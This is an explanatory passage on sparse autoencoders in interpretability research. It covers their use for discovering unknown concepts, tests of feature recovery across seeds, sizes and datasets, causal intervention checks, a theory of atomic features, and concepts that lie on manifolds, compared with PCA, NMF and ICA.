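The results on probing and steering discouraged many researchers, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs lower priority. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests evaluated SAEs on the wrong use. Detection and steering both start with a concept the analyst has chosen. A probe or prompt can target that concept directly, while with an SAE the analyst has to find it in a reconstruction that has lost some information. But no one can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. An SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts, which the analyst can search for the ones that matter.

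Their main example is a study of which concepts in news headlines predict how many readers click. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about surprise attract more readers. This approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models or word counts, and human raters found them more helpful. Selecting directly from the original representations, without the SAE, also gave worse results. Movva led that study as well, so it isn't independent support.

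The other main example comes from research on how language models work. Asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a model had a feature for "rabbit" active before it began the second line. The researchers then changed the model's activations and confirmed that it was planning the rhyme in advance. When the model added 36 and 59, one feature stood for a sum ending in 5 and another for a sum of roughly 40 and 50. An analyst would have been unlikely to train probes for these in advance. (The researchers used transcoders instead of standard SAEs.)

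Peng, Movva and colleagues add that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. If an analyst uses a feature to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, they can label the headlines for surprise and test the idea without the SAE. A feature that misses half of the surprising headlines would be a poor detector but may still lead to the right hypothesis. A successful hypothesis therefore isn't evidence that the network uses the feature.

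Kantamneni and colleagues had already found that SAEs' advantage in discovery can be smaller than it looks. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, an SAE feature for punctuation revealed that the AI texts usually ended in a full stop, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the final punctuation. But a logistic probe on raw activations, run over a large collection of other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation. Another SAE feature led them to mislabelled sentences in a grammar dataset, and the raw-activation probe found those too. They grant that an SAE can find many separate patterns, while a probe gives only the single direction that best fits the labels.

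The distinction between known and unknown concepts explains much of the disagreement, but it supports other unsupervised decomposition methods as much as SAEs. ICA and semi-NMF also produce candidate concepts without using labels, and neither is among the alternatives that Peng, Movva and colleagues describe for the headline study.

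## Testing whether the recovered features are right

Benchmark scores don't establish whether a method has found a layer's features, but several checks can rule out wrong answers. Running them in this order makes sense because failing an early check usually makes the later ones pointless.

| Check | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Plant known features in synthetic activations and run the method on them | Some planted features are missing, mixed together or split |
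| Repeat the real run with a new random seed, then with new data | Many features have no close match in the other run |
| Change the number of features | Features disappear or change as the dictionary grows |
| Change the activation along each feature | A random direction has as large an effect, or unrelated concepts change too |

### Planted features

The synthetic data should resemble the real layer in its dimensions, noise and sparsity, and some features should occur together. The test should also cover more than one setting. For example, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* compared a new SAE design with standard ones in 300 synthetic settings and reported that the new design had better recovery in 288 of them.

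Including a case with an obvious answer also helps catch mistakes in the experiment itself. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained small networks to store 20 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature can have its own direction. Yet when each feature was zero on 99% of inputs, about 82% of the features seemed to be in superposition. Rare features appear in few batches, so 1,500 training steps were too few. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own direction.

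A planted test can also show which features a method fails to recover consistently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, planted 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but each of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The runs still agreed on the plane more than expected by chance. On average 1.6 of the 20 were active at once, and a sum of two directions in a crowded plane can also be written using many other small sets of directions, as with f1, f2 and f3 in the running example.

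### New seeds

Paulo and Belrose tested real models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained the SAEs for each model on the same activations in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They paired the units of two SAEs one to one, once by reading direction and once by writing direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The 30% agreement mentioned earlier was between two SAEs with 131,000 units each, trained on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B. For SAEs with 32,768 units trained on Pythia-160M, the share was 42%.

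Chance can't explain the matches, because in Pythia's 768 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature. But the threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since two directions with that cosine are 45 degrees apart. Units that training has left unused are worth removing before matching. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) keeps only units whose reading and writing directions have a cosine above 0.1 with each other.

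Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description was 86.5% accurate at identifying the text that activated it. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. Each run therefore seems to miss some interpretable features.

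Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as SAEs became wider or had more active units, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, but Gerasimov and colleagues show that this stability can have drawbacks. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The two SAEs below have 16,384 units each and were trained on the same layer of GPT-2.

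| SAE | Active units | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 10% | 89% |

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that sparsity can strongly affect whether separate training runs find the same features. They trained three TopK SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. With 64 active units, 64% of the features had a match in both other runs, but with 256 active units, only 3% did. This disagreement is unsurprising, because 256 is half the number of dimensions, so the sparsity limit rules out very little.

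### Which features come back

Unstable features seem to matter less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with the TopK settings in the table. Because stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable features also mentioned spelling more often, with 39% containing the word "substring", against 11% for stable features.

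Longer training reduced the instability, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The unstable features in one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those in another. The researchers' explanation is that SAEs find the same regions of the activation space but learn different directions within them, as with the 20 planted features in a plane. They acknowledge that this may not explain every unstable feature.

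The most useful control was a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned no concepts. Sparse autoencoders trained on it had hardly any features that reappeared in another run, although automatic descriptions of their features could still score highly. A plausible description is therefore weaker evidence than a match in another run that a feature is right.

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for signs of stability in a single run. A classifier that used six simple statistics separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single statistic was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.82. Crowded features were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

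A crowded feature might match a neighbour of its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues also compared the coefficients. The coefficients of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while those of second-best matches were almost uncorrelated. This seems inconsistent with the planted plane, where the most crowded features were the least stable, so groups like that are probably not the main source of crowding in Pythia-70M.

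Retraining on different data is a harder test of the features than retraining with a different seed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* found that changing the training dataset altered the set of learned features more than changing the seed or any other setting it tested.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs can disagree like this even if there is a single true dictionary of features to find. Their theory starts from the postulate described at the beginning, which limits each input to k active features. It also requires feature directions to be spread out enough that no combination of up to 2k features nearly cancels, and coefficients can't be negative.

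Their first theorem concerns uniqueness. It assumes that the activations are rich, which means that every set of k features occurs together with sufficiently varied coefficients. Suppose another dictionary that also meets the postulate's conditions rebuilds every activation exactly. It must be the true dictionary, up to the order of its features, if any of these holds:

- It has n features and uses at most k at a time.
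- It uses fewer than k at a time, whatever its size.
- It has fewer than n features and uses fewer than 2k at a time.

Hillar and Sommer's theorem covers only the first case, in which n and k are already known. In the third case, leaving out even one feature doubles the length of some code. In the running example with k = 1, every activation is a multiple of f1, f2 or f3. A dictionary with only two directions can match at most two of these features, so it needs both directions (2k = 2) to represent the third.

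An SAE has fewer units than there are features and reconstructs activations only approximately, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to it. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, does cover small dictionaries. Let p_j be the share of inputs on which feature j is active, with the most common feature first. A dictionary of m features recovers feature i, as closely as desired, if

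$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j=m+1}^{n} p_j$$

where the constant C depends on how close the recovery has to be. The sum is the total prevalence of the features that don't fit into the dictionary. In other words, a small dictionary doesn't invent its own concepts to make the best of its limited size. It recovers the most common true features, and a larger dictionary recovers more of them.

The principle assumes that the dictionary uses the true k and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It also assumes that every input has exactly k active features, that their coefficients vary over the whole range between 0 and 1, and that no feature always occurs with another. A third theorem relaxes this last assumption for simple hierarchies, such as a general feature with two specific ones below it. For these hierarchies, a large enough dictionary has units that are active on the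 right inputs, although their directions may still be mixed.

The guarantee is weak. If the prevalence of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i² and C is 1, the theorem guarantees only that a dictionary of 4,096 features contains the 64 most common. If prevalence falls as 1/i, as word frequencies roughly do, and there are a million features, the prevalences of those beyond the 4,096 most common add up to about 5.5 times that of the most common one, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more features than this in simulations, and expect that stronger theorems are possible.

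### Changing the size and the data

The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on 90 million texts. In the 4,096-unit SAEs, 73% of the directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs. When they matched features by the correlation of their coefficients instead, the figures were 60% and 66%.

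Persistence across sizes is not strong evidence on its own, because PCA would get a perfect score: its first components stay the same however many more an analyst adds. The second test is more informative because it changes the data. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 units on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Any two SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA, where the median was 1%.

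The theory also predicts that a general feature may disappear as an SAE grows and return when the SAE is larger still. In the Gemini SAE with 512 units, one unit detected the initial letter "a" and was active on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". With 2,048 units, the corresponding unit was active on only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" unit had absorbed part of the "a" direction. With 131,072 units, the figure was 95%. However, the smaller SAEs also had fewer active units, and the dip disappeared when the researchers gave them the same number of active units as the largest SAE. An overly tight sparsity limit may therefore be the main cause of splitting, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results also suggest.

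About 30% of the features in the smaller SAEs did not persist, and between 41% and 74% were not shared across datasets. These could be rare features or mixtures, but the theory gives no way to tell which. The theorem's guarantees depend on prevalence, yet prevalence is a poor predictor of which features are recovered. In Lim and colleagues' study, how often a feature was active predicted its stability with an AUROC of only 0.61, and Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched features that were more active than the ones every run shared. This doesn't refute the theory, because a unit that mixes several features can also be active often, but it suggests that something other than prevalence matters.

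The choice of model may matter too. An embedding summarises a whole text, and no one has yet tested the theory in the same way on the residual stream or on MLP blocks like the one where Paulo and Belrose found 30% agreement. The theorems also require the true k, which no one knows for a real model.

### Intervening on a feature

A feature can come back in every run and still have no effect on the network's behaviour. To test for an effect, an analyst can do the following:

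1. On inputs where the feature is active, subtract its contribution c_j f_j from the activation, let the network continue, and record how the output changes.
2. On inputs where the feature is absent, add it at a typical strength.
3. Make changes of the same size along many random directions.
4. Compare the feature's effect on its own concept with the effects of the random directions, and with its effect on other concepts.

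Comparing features with random directions is fairer when the random directions lie within the dimensions that the activations occupy. If activations occupy only 36 of 256 dimensions, as in the AlphaZero example, an ordinary random direction has just 14% of its squared length in those dimensions. The rest may have no effect on the network, which would make almost any feature look impressive by comparison.

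Checking other concepts can reveal that a direction is wrong even when it has the desired effect. In the running example, the logistic probe's direction for f1 raises c1 but also lowers c2.

Bal's study shows why a good cosine match can't replace this test. It used a toy network that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions, and SAEs with 128 units. A feature counted as recovered if some unit's writing direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and checked whether the matched unit became active. In a good SAE, all 22 features counted as recovered, but two of the matched units were never active. In a worse SAE, 18 features counted as recovered, and three of the matched units were never active. Removing these inactive units would have no effect on the output for those inputs.

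According to the paper's abstract, a much higher share, up to 77%, of the features that passed the cosine test had no causal effect. That figure comes from an earlier run of the worse SAE, in which 17 of the 22 matched units were never active. But the 22 include matches that failed the cosine test, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed it.

Most of the inactive matches occurred because the toy network had stored some features as opposite pairs, f and −f, and the SAE had learned one unit for both. An absolute cosine counts both as recovered, but the unit is active only for f. In the good SAE, the two inactive matches had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. These units couldn't detect −f, but pushing one of them in the negative direction could still produce it, moving the intended feature 310 times as much as the average of the others. Keeping the sign of the cosine when matching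 would reveal this problem.

A unit can also have a good writing direction and still fail to rank among the K active units. In one case, a unit was so close to the cutoff that running the calculation on Windows instead of Linux changed whether it was active.

These results come from one small synthetic network, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts with the concept and eight without. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, which is too few to estimate a rate, and one of the seven matched units was never active.

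### Concepts that need more than one direction

All of these checks assume that a concept has one direction, but some concepts seem to need a plane or a larger subspace. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) varied one concept at a time in a fixed sentence and found that the activations of Llama 3.1 8B followed smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Days of the week lay around a loop, and colours lay on a curved surface. Moving an activation gradually from the "Wednesday" region to the "Thursday" region changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

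Suppose a concept's activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Three evenly spaced units can reconstruct every point on the circle with non-negative coefficients. But if only one unit may be active at a time, each unit approximates the points on a short arc, and N evenly spaced units leave an error of up to sin(π/N). Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 units, and keeping it below 0.01 takes more than 300. An analyst inspecting these units one by one would find hundreds of similar features and might never notice the circle.

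Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the number of units an SAE needs to represent a concept grows exponentially with the concept's dimension. If the concept fills an s-dimensional subspace, representing it with one active unit and an error of at most ε requires on the order of (1/ε)^(s−1) units.

They also prove that a penalty on the sum of the coefficients pushes an SAE towards such solutions. As with absorption, reconstructing an activation with one unit that points in its direction incurs a smaller penalty than combining two units, so adding units around the circle lowers the penalty. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, but their limit on active units creates a similar pressure.

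The sparsity level affects how an SAE divides up a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues planted 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions and trained TopK SAEs on mixtures of them. The SAEs broke each manifold into pieces when very few units were active, and covered each one with a small fixed group of units when about four were active. When far more were active, many redundant units overlapped.

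SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B behaved like the last group. Bhalla and colleagues tested five designs and found that reconstructing a manifold took far more units than the manifold has dimensions. On the manifold for calendar years, some units responded to the final digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Spreading a manifold across many units could explain why steering with a single feature often works badly, since it pushes the activation off the manifold instead of along it. It could also explain part of the instability across seeds, because a circle, for example, can be divided into arcs in many equally good ways.

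In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out that the type of SAE also matters. TopK uses the same number of units for every input, so it implicitly assumes that all concepts have the same dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more units for some concepts than for others, but they assume that a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest.

One remedy is to group the units after training. Bhalla and colleagues did this by fitting a statistical model of which units tend to be active together and which exclude each other. This method grouped the right units for colours, days and temperatures, while grouping by the cosine between writing directions did not. They also found an unexpected group related to measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

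Dalili and Mahdavi changed the SAE so that each hidden unit is a block of several directions. The encoder keeps the blocks with the largest total activity, and a penalty removes unneeded directions from each block. They prove that, for a single concept in isolation, the best solution puts the concept's whole subspace in one block. On GPT-2, average absorption in the first-letter task was 4.6%, compared with 11.4% for an ordinary TopK SAE trained on the same data. The features were no easier to describe, with automatic interpretability scores of 0.833 and 0.831.

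Peng and colleagues doubt that curved shapes require a different kind of feature. They show that ordinary features can produce a curve if neighbouring ones tend to be active together, and that small sets of SAE features reproduce the curves for dates and colours. Retraining the SAE with new random seeds could help decide between the two views. It should find the same features around a circle if those features are real, but divide the circle in different places if only the circle is real.

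### The same fault in PCA, NMF and ICA

Direct methods also return single directions, so a circular concept causes trouble for them too, but it looks different in each.

PCA is good at finding the plane of a circle because it needs only two components. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle, the two components have equal variance, and their axes depend on the sample. A component might contrast Monday with Thursday in one run and Tuesday with Friday in the next. Two nearly equal singular values are a sign that the axes may be unstable.

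The activations form a cone with a round cross-section, so NMF has no edges to find. Three factors can still fit the activations exactly by forming a triangle around the circle, if the triangle's corners are non-negative. But the triangle can rotate, so different random starts give different factors, none of which corresponds to an actual value of the concept. The procedure that picks pure activations treats every point on the circle as pure, so it keeps returning new values of the same concept as separate features.

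ICA gives the most misleading result. Its main assumption is that the components are independent, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle are uncorrelated without being independent. The angle ICA returns is arbitrary because the kurtosis is the same in every direction in the plane. That kurtosis is also high enough to make the component look like an excellent sparse feature. If the concept is present on 1% of inputs, the excess kurtosis is 147, compared with 97 for an equally rare feature with coefficients of ±1.

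In all three cases, comparing subspaces reveals more than comparing directions. If the columns of Q and Q′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the planes found in two runs, the singular values of QᵀQ′ are the cosines of the angles between the planes. Both equal 1 if the planes are identical. If the planes agree but the directions within them do not, it helps to plot the activations in the plane. A ring suggests one two-dimensional concept, while separate rays from the origin suggest several ordinary features that happen to share a plane.
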